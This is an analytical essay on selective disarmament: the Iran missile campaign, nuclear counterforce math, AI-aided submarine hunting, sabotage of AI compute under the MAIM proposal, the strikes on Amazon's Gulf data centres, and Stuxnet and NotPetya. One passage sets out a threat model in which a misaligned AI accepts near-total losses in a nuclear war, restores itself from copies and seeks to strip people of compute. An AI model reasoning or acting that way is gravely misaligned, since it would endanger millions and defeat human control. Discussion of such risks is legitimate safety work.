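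The attackers often knew where the tunnel entrances were but did not have enough of the right bombs. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the Pentagon had a limited stock of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China or North Korea. Commanders therefore chose to seal many entrances instead of destroying the whole sites. More knowledge would not have changed that much. This counts against blaming every failure to disarm an opponent on a lack of information, since some targets are hard to destroy.

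Sealing the entrance to a missile site disables it only until someone reopens it. Foreign sources told The Jerusalem Post that Iranian bulldozer teams could sometimes do this in less than a day. The United States and Israel began to attack the bulldozers as well, but a country of about 90 million people has a great many bulldozers, and most of them have nothing to do with missiles. An attacker who spares the population also leaves alive the people who can dig out the sites.

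It is hard to say how selective the 2026 campaign was. Middle East Eye's *Iran still maintains half its missile launchers and drones, US assessment finds* reports that by early April the World Health Organization had documented at least 20 attacks on health care in Iran, with at least nine deaths. That count excludes deaths at other sites, such as those from a strike on a school in Minab, so it is a poor guide to the total number of deaths.

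### What Iran dug out and rebuilt

The April 7 ceasefire gave Iran time, and by early May American estimates of its remaining arsenal had risen. The Washington Post's sources said Iran had about 75 percent of its prewar mobile launchers and 70 percent of its missiles. It had reopened almost all of its underground stores, repaired some damaged missiles and finished others that had been nearly complete when the war began.

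The New York Times followed with a similar account of classified assessments from the same weeks. It put both launchers and missiles at about 70 percent. It also reported that Iran had regained access to roughly 90 percent of its underground storage and launch sites, and to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, although some of these were only partly working. Others have repeated these figures widely. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, relied on the same two newspaper reports when it judged that the war had achieved far less than the administration promised. These sources should count as one body of evidence from one government's intelligence agencies.

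The administration rejected them. A White House spokesperson said that anyone who thought Iran had rebuilt its military was "either delusional or a mouthpiece" for the Revolutionary Guard, the force that runs most of Iran's missiles. The anonymous officials could be wrong too, but they were contradicting their own leaders, and later evidence mostly supports the officials' claims.

Digging out tunnels probably doesn't explain the whole increase from half of Iran's launchers in April to 70 or 75 percent in May. If the April figure already included buried launchers, reopening the tunnels would not have raised it. Either Iran had repaired many damaged launchers or the April estimate was too low.

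The strikes did more lasting harm to factories than to tunnels, because factories take longer to rebuild than tunnels take to reopen. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, counts more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites among the targets of the strikes from 2024 to 2026, along with almost 20 for cruise missiles and more than 20 for drones. In *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026), he argues that the attackers concentrated on bottlenecks such as propulsion and guidance and severely damaged the industry. Iran could perhaps still assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from parts stockpiled before the war, but Lamson distinguishes this from being able to make the parts.

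Others saw a faster recovery. By July, satellite images showed Iran rebuilding missile bases, bridges, ports and production facilities, according to *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). In October, *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes* (Ben Ari, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Iran remained well stocked and that Russia was supplying more missiles. The White House disputed this as well.

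The most recent figures, from November 2026, suggest that air strikes have only partly disarmed Iran. American officials believe that it has between 1,500 and 2,500 ballistic missiles, and a Western official says that it is making up to 50 more a month, about half the prewar rate. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) contrasts these figures with Hegseth's claim in April that American strikes had "finished completely destroying Iran's defense-industrial base." The largest missile plants are still out of action, but Iran continues to make missiles.

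The November range fits the American estimate from the spring better than the Israeli one. Israeli intelligence officers thought in April that Iran had about 1,000 ballistic missiles left. Even if Iran had made 50 a month since then, it would now have about 1,350, which is below the range. The American estimate from May implies about 1,750 missiles at that time and a little over 2,000 now, which is in the middle of the range. The comparison is rough because the May figure also covered cruise missiles, any Russian deliveries would add to the total, and American officials have low confidence in the November range. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* quotes Lamson's remark to The Wall Street Journal that such counts can be very uncertain "even with all the classified information."

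The campaign might have gone better for the attackers if they had not stopped in April. The fuel plants bombed in 1944 stayed shut because the bombers returned, but nobody has struck Iran's missile factories since the ceasefire. Continuing, however, would have further depleted American missile stocks. In about five weeks the United States used roughly 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, close to the number it had left, and more than 1,000 Tomahawks, about ten times what it buys in a year.

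Drones would be even harder to eliminate. One American official told The Washington Post that Iran can build them in small warehouses and other places that are easy to hide. They also matter more than ballistic missiles for closing the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran doesn't need many. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, said that once one drone hits a ship, nobody will insure the oil tankers.

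## Could nuclear arsenals be disabled without mass deaths?

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the United States and Israel could miss half of its launchers without losing a city. An attacker who missed half of a nuclear arsenal would probably lose many cities, so nuclear planners have spent decades studying how to disarm an enemy completely. Their work also allows a closer comparison between disabling and killing than most wars do, because an attacker can aim the same warheads at an enemy's weapons or at its people.

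Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons counterforce, and an attack on its cities and economy countervalue. A second strike is nuclear retaliation with the weapons that survive a first attack. If a country can count on its second strike, attacking it with nuclear weapons is close to suicide, and nuclear deterrence is based on the expectation of that retaliation. Counterforce is selective disabling only if the people who live around the weapons survive.

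### What the attacker has to know

A countervalue attack requires little targeting information beyond a map and a census, because cities cannot be moved or hidden. It also requires little accuracy. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986), in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, assumed that a one-megaton explosion over an American city would start fires out to a distance of 8 to 15 kilometers, so a warhead that lands a kilometer off still destroys the city.

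A counterforce attacker has to know which silos hold missiles and where the other side's mobile launchers, submarines, bombers and command posts are. This information has to stay correct until the warheads land, about 30 minutes after launch for missiles fired between Russia and the United States. Leitenberg (2026) argues that nobody can simply state a country's counterforce capability, because it depends partly on what the other side does. If the country under attack fires its missiles as soon as its sensors detect the attack, which is called launching on warning, the attacker's warheads will hit empty silos.

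Von Hippel (2017) points out in *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability”* that a few warheads could gravely wound a large country, while a counterforce attack needs many because it has to cover missiles, command centers, weapon stores and even the airports to which bombers might scatter. Target lists also tend to grow. The American list for 1959 had 4,609 aim points, 178 of them in Moscow, and these included railroad yards and an antibiotics plant. Several major cities each had one aim point labeled "population." In 1961 the US Strategic Air Command estimated that its war plan would kill 600 million people.

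The difference in numbers still affects policy. Lieber and Press (2023) suggested in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* that the United States reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting enemy civilians, to avoid the costs and risks of a new nuclear arms competition.

Some counterforce targets are as easy to look up as cities. Daugherty and his coauthors could learn from Air Force Magazine which American cities had nuclear bombers based nearby. The hardest things to find out are where submarines and mobile launchers are, and whether a missile is still in its silo.

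### How many people die when the targets are weapons

Daugherty and colleagues compared three hypothetical attacks on the United States, each using about 100 one-megaton warheads. The first hit the centers of the 100 largest urban areas, the second hit 101 arms factories, and the third hit 99 nuclear targets such as bomber bases, naval bases, weapon stores and command posts.

Even the attack on nuclear targets could kill more than 10 million people, because many of the sites were near cities. Chicago, Phoenix and Sacramento had bombers or refueling aircraft nearby, and Washington had the Pentagon. Aiming at factories instead of city centers saved few lives. The highest estimate for any of the attacks was 56 million deaths.

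None of the three would have disarmed the United States, since they left out its missile silos. The researchers therefore also modeled a full counterforce attack, using almost 3,000 warheads against 1,215 targets. They estimated 13 to 34 million deaths, not counting later deaths from hunger and disease. The range comes from uncertainty about winds, fires and people's sensitivity to radiation.

The US government's first estimate was much lower. In March 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that a limited attack on military targets might cause 15,000 to 25,000 casualties. Six months later he estimated that an attack on the missile silos would cause about a million deaths and one on the bomber bases half a million. An expert panel then objected that the Pentagon had not modeled an attack designed to destroy as many missiles and bombers as possible, and that it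 had assumed people would have shelters stocked for 30 days. In July 1975 the Pentagon raised its estimate to between 3.2 and 16.3 million deaths.

These figures describe different attacks, so they don't measure a single error. But they suggest that an attack mild enough to kill few people would also have left much of the arsenal intact, and they show how badly a well-informed official could misjudge who would die.

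### Accurate missiles and hardened silos

According to *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017), planners protect nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers (hardening), moving and hiding them (concealment), and spreading them across many bases and types of weapon (redundancy). Lieber and Press argue that better accuracy has undermined hardening, better sensors are undermining concealment, and arms cuts since the Cold War have reduced redundancy.

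In 1985 a warhead on the best American land-based missile had an estimated chance of about 54 percent of destroying a hardened silo, and one on a submarine missile had a 9 percent chance. By 2017 the chances were about 74 percent for the land-based missile and 80 percent for the submarine missile. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of the research behind these estimates, gives 90 percent for the submarine warhead instead of 80.

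*The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, a shorter article by Lieber and Press, applies these odds to 200 silos. With two warheads aimed at each silo, a 1985 strike would have left 42 intact. They write that a comparable strike in 2018 could destroy all 200.

The 1985 result is easy to reproduce. A silo survives if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.46 × 0.46, or about 21 percent, and 21 percent of 200 silos is 42. The same calculation gives the average number of surviving silos for other failure rates, if the warheads fail independently.

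| Chance per warhead | One warhead per silo | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 92 | 42.3 | 19.5 |
| 75% | 50 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 40 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |

Better accuracy alone doesn't let an attacker destroy all the silos with two warheads apiece. The attacker also has to send more warheads or replace the missiles that fail.

For most of the nuclear age, sending more warheads at a silo did not help much, because a warhead that exploded close to the ground but too far away to destroy the silo raised dust that could wreck the warheads that followed. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have almost removed this problem, because they now either hit or break down on the way, and a missile that breaks down raises no dust over the target. Crews can also reassign a failed missile's target to a spare within minutes. Lieber and Press do not know whether American war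 plans make full use of this.

They acknowledge that the model leaves out factors including the quality of target intelligence and the possibility of launch on warning. They present it as evidence of a trend rather than an estimate of how vulnerable any particular arsenal is.

Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT replied to the article in 2018. They accepted that silos had become more vulnerable but thought this had limited strategic importance, because only the United States and Russia then kept a significant share of their weapons in silos, and both had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. Lieber and Press answered that many nuclear states keep aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters and control them from hardened command posts, and that both the shelters and the posts are becoming vulnerable for the same reason.

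### Smaller warheads

Accuracy can also reduce deaths. By the formula given earlier, an attacker who halves the miss distance can halve the weapon's destructive radius, which requires only an eighth of the explosive force.

Fallout may matter more than blast to the death toll. A large warhead that explodes near the ground vaporizes soil, which falls back as radioactive dust over a wide area. According to Ludvik's *Article Review 88* (2017), Lieber and Press show that an accurate weapon of low explosive power can destroy a hardened target from high enough above the ground to avoid this, which radically reduces expected civilian deaths. A 2026 article by Govind Pimpale, discussed below, estimates that a counterforce strike of this kind would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

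In 1974 Schlesinger also told the Senate that deaths would be roughly in the tens of thousands, before closer study raised the figure into the millions. The new claim has a better basis because weapons are now far more accurate, but it still depends on how many targets there are and how close they are to people. It also assumes that the attacker knows exactly where each target is.

That last assumption fails for mobile missiles. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describes the usual unclassified model, in which the attacker learns roughly where a launcher is and then bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. Unless the launcher is far from any town, this loses much of the benefit of small warheads, which were supposed to keep deaths low.

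Conventional weapons would kill fewer people still. Lieber and Press believe these weapons can destroy most types of counterforce targets, while Carr and MacDonald call this claim too broad and unsupported. The 2025 attack on Fordo fits the skeptics' view better, because the largest conventional bombs collapsed the entrance but left the underground plant standing.

Ludvik notes that in past crises, leaders who considered a preventive strike on a nuclear arsenal strongly preferred conventional weapons. No crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to strike first ended in a disarming strike, which he attributes to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography.

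### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Lieber and Press estimated how much of North Korea's road network the United States could watch with modern sensors. They found that radar satellites could image the roads around missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and that drones could watch the whole network continuously. A truck averaging 30 kilometers an hour could be 45 kilometers away by the next satellite pass, so an attacker would be relying on the drones.

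Ludvik notes that Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that these results don't apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Carr and MacDonald add that the argument covers the seekers' advances without comparing them with what the hiders will do in response. Evidence from Iran is also discouraging for the seekers, since American intelligence thought about half of the launchers there were intact after a month of bombing. Lieber and Press say intelligence on mobile targets remains the biggest obstacle to effective counterforce.

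Submarines are harder to find than trucks. A search may have to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

Lieber and Press nevertheless think that hiding submarines will become harder, partly because the US Navy was good at following Soviet ones during the Cold War. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), which the journal printed with an answer from Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that this record gives no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable. They say the argument assumes that past progress in listening for submarines will continue, and ignores physical limits. They would start from the greatest distance at which anyone can detect an American submarine, which depends on how much noise it makes. That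 noise level is secret, and the best public estimate, 90 to 110 decibels, dates from the 1980s.

Saperstein had raised a similar objection a year earlier, telling Lieber and Press that the laws of physics would protect submarines from any improvement in sensors. They replied that submarines had not always been safe, since the United States had at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. New American submarines also have to evade the sensors of the next 30 to 40 years. Their case is stronger for Russian and Chinese submarines, which face the American lead in undersea warfare, than for the American ones that Snyder and Pelopidas discuss.

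Lieber and Press rely partly on a 2015 study by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, for their account of the Cold War. Winter-Levy cites the same study on 80,000 Hours but reads it more cautiously. In his account, the United States had an advantage at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, but never enough for a successful disarming strike. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open ocean. The Soviets were also slow to change how they built and used their submarines. An attacker today could not count on having all these advantages at once. American submarines, for example, sail straight into the Atlantic and Pacific.

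Hiding weapons, unlike hardening them, can fail suddenly. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy because an arsenal that was safe may become completely vulnerable almost overnight if the other side works out how to find the hidden weapons, and the arsenal's owner may not know.

### Could AI find them all?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to make a disarming strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s. Pimpale argues that the cost of countering nuclear arsenals has protected them more than physical limits have. If an enemy can build a missile for $1 million and each interceptor costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. A country whose AI did most of the design and engineering might build interceptors for $100,000, and could make similar savings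 on satellites and underwater drones.

He doesn't claim that any one sensor would find submarines reliably. Satellite radar can detect the surface wake of a moving submarine only in certain conditions, and satellite lasers need clear weather. Either would locate a submarine only briefly, so the attacker would need underwater drones to follow it.

A surprise attack would need less searching. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, and most of their submarines and bombers at known bases. The attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build what it needs in two to five years.

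Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are much more doubtful. They accept that AI is well suited to sorting through satellite images and intercepted signals, and could greatly shrink the area an attacker must search for mobile launchers. But they expect defenders to respond, often cheaply, by hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks and driving their launchers faster. At sea, defenders can create false targets by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, and the ocean's growing background noise already makes real submarines hard to pick out. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

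An attacker also cannot rehearse the attack. It cannot test its tracking system by destroying every submarine once, and malware tested on a model of the enemy's command network is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of that network. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply accept an AI system's output as showing, with 100 percent certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are.

The disagreement is largely about speed. Pimpale thinks that a country with better AI could develop answers to its rival's countermeasures faster than the rival could invent new ones. Winter-Levy agrees that a short window of vulnerability is possible, but doubts that an attacker would be confident enough to use it, since the attacker would need to know that it had found every submarine, truck and silo at the same moment. Netting and decoys support his view for mobile launchers, because a country can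 make them without advanced AI. Pimpale's case is stronger for the few submarines on patrol in peacetime, since building more is expensive and takes years.

Even Pimpale thinks the search will probably miss some submarines, launchers or missiles. In the longer essay he writes that missile defense is therefore what makes the whole plan viable. Current American defenses against long-range missiles consist of 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of success.

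### Why a nearly successful strike is a disaster

An attacker who destroys 90 percent of an army's ammunition depots has largely succeeded. But even Lieber and Press, who are more optimistic about counterforce than most, consider a strike that destroys 90 percent of a nuclear arsenal a failure, because the remaining weapons could still inflict a devastating counterattack.

The casualty estimates from 1986 show why. If an attack destroys 90 percent of a 1,000-warhead arsenal, 100 warheads survive, the same number as in each limited attack that Daugherty and colleagues modeled. They noted that for the same reason even a 99 percent effective missile defense might not have prevented a catastrophe. Their figures imply that the Soviet Union had roughly 9,000 strategic warheads, so about 90 would have got through.

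Submarines make this worse because the weapons on board survive or are destroyed together. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If 44 interceptors each targeted a different warhead, they would stop about 24.

Suppose that a country has five submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one submarine escapes. Suppose also that the first strike kills 50,000 people and that each submarine that escapes kills 10 million. All of these numbers are made up, though 10 million is low compared with the 1986 estimates. The expected number of deaths from retaliation is then 2.5 million, fifty times the number from the first strike. To reduce it to 50,000, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each submarine.

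The first strike in this example is selective and kills relatively few people. The retaliation would be indiscriminate and kill many more, since Pimpale expects the surviving missiles to be aimed at population centers, infrastructure and factories. An enemy with only a few weapons left has little reason to fire them at silos that the attacker may already have emptied.

Disabling command and communications systems instead of the weapons could trigger the launch that the attacker wanted to prevent. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if the national leadership was gone.

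Talk of disarming strikes can be dangerous even if no one attacks. Von Hippel warns that it encourages the other side to launch on warning, and warning systems produce false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet system misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. In 1995 Russian operators mistook a scientific rocket launched from Norway for a submarine missile. If people in Moscow had thought a surprise attack more plausible, they might have been less willing to wait.

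These calculations assume an attacker that cares about its own cities. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also doubts that finding and destroying every weapon would work on its own. But a commenter argues that an AI could be "fine with 99% destruction" of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because it could restore itself from surviving copies. The post's writer agrees that a misaligned AI would have fewer qualms than a government about such losses. Such an AI could attack knowing much less about where the weapons are, and the retaliation would still kill millions of people.

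## Can computing power be taken away selectively?

An AI that planned to restore itself from copies after a nuclear war would need working computers to run them. It would therefore want to take computing power from people without losing its own, but both rely on the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings.

### "Burn all GPUs"

The best-known proposal for taking away the world's computing power comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In 2022 he used "burn all GPUs" as an example of something a friendly AI might do. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI. The first team to build a powerful AI that did what they wanted would have it send out microscopic machines to find and melt these chips, so that nobody else could build a dangerous AI.

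Yudkowsky himself calls the plan unrealistic. The machines would have to move around in the open without harming people or anything people depend on. He thinks building an AI that could safely direct them would be much harder than carrying out the easiest plan he can think of.

The physical task is a pure case of selective disabling no matter who did it, since the machines would destroy one kind of object everywhere on Earth and hurt nobody. Critics asked how the machines would identify what to melt. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work more slowly, and people can pool many small computers over the internet. Chip designers could also work out what the machines detected and disguise new chips. Melting more kinds of computers to be safe would do more damage to the economy. One critic thought it would be fairly straightforward to set civilization back a generation by causing a catastrophe,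 but really hard to destroy some computers and spare others.

An AI that could build such machines could probably also deal with disguised chips. So a very advanced AI might manage the task, but a weaker one would still find the catastrophe easier.

Burning the chips once would not be enough, because factories would keep making them. In Yudkowsky's version, the machines therefore also stop anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, roughly 70 percent of the capacity in use at any time is less than a year old. If someone destroyed every AI chip but left the factories alone, the factories could replace the lost capacity in about 17 months, even at the past year's average rate of production.

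### Where the chips are

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million "H100 equivalents," a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022. If capacity has kept growing at the same rate, the total in December 2026 is about three times as high.

Much of this capacity is in large data centers. Colossus, a data center in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 200,000 AI chips by March 2025, according to a study of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. About 75 percent of the computing power they could count was in the United States and 15 percent was in China, but their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

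Nobody can hide data centers of that size for long, and companies usually announce them. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon recently unveiled a $6 billion data center campus in Louisiana, its third in the state.

If all 15 million H100 equivalents were in data centers the size of Colossus, there would be only 75 sites. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one would have about a 47 percent chance of destroying them all, compared with 13 percent for the 200 targets in the earlier example. In reality, an attacker would face many more targets, because universities, companies and governments own many smaller clusters, and people own a very large number of gaming computers with GPUs. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of graphics cards a year.

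The scattered chips would be more useful for running AI models than for training them. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more with fast connections between them, and home computers on ordinary internet lines are a poor substitute. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. One server with eight high-end chips can run many of the larger open-weight models, which anyone can download. If 1 percent of the 15 million chips survived, that would be enough for about 19,000 such servers.

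An attacker could stop people from training new frontier models by destroying a fairly small number of sites whose locations are public. To stop people from running any capable AI at all, it would have to find many small, mobile targets. Models are also easy to copy, so a good one that survived on one server could soon be on all the others.

Chip production is more concentrated than chip use. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. An attacker who wanted only to stop the production of new AI chips would have few targets. But the same factories make the processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, so losing them would cause a severe economic shock worldwide, although it would probably kill few people directly.

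### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

Governments may already have reasons to disable one another's compute. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that no major power would let a rival build superintelligent AI first if it could sabotage the rival's project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They contrast their proposal with calls to melt all GPUs.

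Sabotage could escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, the poisoning of AI models and, in more extreme cases, the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want any sabotage to stay selective. They advise governments to build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill city residents. They also want governments to distinguish dangerous AI projects from everyday AI services, so that running a popular chatbot does not provoke an attack.

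Under this plan, the threatened country would do much of the attacker's work of identifying and separating targets. That makes sense between governments that want to limit a war, but the same layout would help anyone else who wanted to disable compute, including a misaligned AI.

Many critics doubt that the sabotage would work or stay limited. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a destroyed data center or move training to another one, and can move its most important projects underground. They add that newer methods of spreading training over many sites make AI projects less dependent on any one site. A strike might also start a larger war. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

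Others worry mainly about what attackers can find out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a government could miss a rival's real advance, or mistake normal activity for a dangerous project and sabotage it. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, also concludes in *Refining MAIM* that MAIM as proposed is unlikely to be effective or stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM can work only if the key people already believe in it, and that someone may always have missed the message. The paper is not entirely against MAIM, since it also argues that an unrestrained race would increase the risk of nuclear escalation.

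A co-author of the MAIM proposal replied under Wildeford and Delaney's article. He suggested treating thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a red line, and argued that such a project would probably take months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that governments would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful question is how to make the threats more stable.

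The critics have a strong point about how long sabotage lasts. MAIM needs to delay a project only until the two sides reach an agreement, so a few months might be enough. But an attacker who wanted to disable people's compute permanently would have to keep finding and destroying whatever they rebuilt. Governments may also make this harder. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and Mueller of RAND, recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict, which is nearly the opposite of keeping it vulnerable.

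### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

Before sunrise on March 1, 2026, the day after the American and Israeli air campaign began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. AWS rents computing power and storage to other organizations. A drone strike near an AWS data center in Bahrain damaged that one too.

AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones," physically separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networks. Customers who spread their work over several zones can carry on if one fails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The system could not cope with an attack on several zones in the same region.

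The strikes disrupted roughly 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Several large banks in the UAE reported problems, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, as did the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan and the ride and delivery company Careem.

Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Bahrain site had been a deliberate target "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work, but nobody outside the military knows whether the strikes affected any of this work. A US Air Force contractor said that the government keeps its more sensitive work in facilities in the United States, though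 the strikes might have affected contractors' data.

In RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia call it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used these data centers for military work. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or the location of each customer's data, and work can move between regions. Jarnecki and Sylvia suggest that Iran may have wanted to scare off foreign investors and disrupt daily life, as well as interfere with military computing.

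If Iran mainly wanted disruption, it needed to know little more than the addresses. To disable American military computing and leave the banks running, it would have had to know which machines were doing the military's work that morning. Accurate drones and satellite photographs could not have provided that information.

Repairs took far longer than Amazon first expected. On March 2, before confirming that a drone strike was the cause, the company first estimated that the Bahrain zone would take "many hours" to recover, then raised its estimate to "at least a day," according to a copy of its updates in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). By April 30 it expected repairs in both countries to take several months, Arab News reported in *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

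In April another Iranian strike reportedly hit the Bahrain facility, and in July Iranian state media said that cruise missiles had "destroyed" it. The July strike seems to have had no effect on Amazon's services, because the company had long since moved its customers elsewhere (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, 2026).

On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening. Most customers had resumed work in other regions,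 from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

Iran's strikes put the Bahrain region out of service for at least half a year, much longer than Iranian crews took to reopen many of their own missile tunnels. But the strikes disrupted most of the computing work only briefly, because it could move to data centers that nobody had attacked.

An attacker that struck every region at once would remove that option, but banks and delivery companies would lose it too, so the attack would become less selective as it became more complete. The Gulf strikes caused financial and commercial disruption that people could mostly work around within weeks, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if the same services failed everywhere.

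The argument that compute can be separated from civilian life is stronger for data centers that only train AI. The Gulf sites ran general storage, databases and business software, which is why so many unrelated companies lost service. A remote data center used only for training would be much closer to an ammunition depot. But companies often use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and an attacker may not be able to tell from outside which they are doing.

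### Stuxnet and NotPetya

An attacker can also use software to disable computers or the machines they control. In two of the best-documented cases, Stuxnet depended on detailed knowledge of its target, while NotPetya spread to organizations its operators had probably never considered.

Stuxnet was software designed to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranian enrichment plant that American bombers attacked in 2025. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. No government has officially admitted making it, but David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed it together. American court documents lend this some support without confirming it. In 2016 James Cartwright, a retired general who had been the second-highest officer in the US military, pleaded guilty to lying to FBI agents who were investigating leaks to reporters, including Sanger.

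According to Sanger, the planners first collected information about how the plant's computers controlled its centrifuges, then tested the software on centrifuges of the same type. The work took years and the resources of two governments.

Stuxnet spread to about 100,000 computers, according to the security company Symantec, but did almost no damage to any of them because it was designed to interfere only with equipment that matched the plant's. As with a weapon that finds its own target, its makers did not need to control where it went, because they had built their knowledge of the plant into the software.

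The effects at Natanz were modest. President Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Reports by UN inspectors suggest that around the start of 2010 Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there. It replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

NotPetya appeared in Ukraine on June 27, 2017. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not recover the files. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for the attack, calling it "reckless and indiscriminate" and part of an effort to destabilize Ukraine. Russia denies responsibility. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, including attacks on Ukraine's power grid. None of them has stood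 trial.

The software quickly spread beyond Ukraine. At the American drug company Merck, it infected about 10,000 computers within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and eventually more than 40,000, according to a New Jersey appeals court's 2023 ruling in an insurance dispute. The US indictment says that Heritage Valley Health System, which runs hospitals in Pennsylvania, lost its surgery, cardiology and radiology computer systems for about a week. A FedEx subsidiary, a large American drug company and Heritage Valley together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the Justice Department.

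NotPetya took skill and preparation, but its operators didn't need to know about a hospital system in Pennsylvania to hit it. To spare it, they would have had to know that it was exposed or design the software to leave such places alone, as Stuxnet's makers had done.

These are only two cases, and the attackers had different aims. Stuxnet's makers apparently wanted the damage to look like ordinary breakdowns, which limited how much they could do at once. Still, the selective attack took years of study and damaged about a ninth of one plant's centrifuges, while the indiscriminate one disabled far more machines, across far more places, in a single day.

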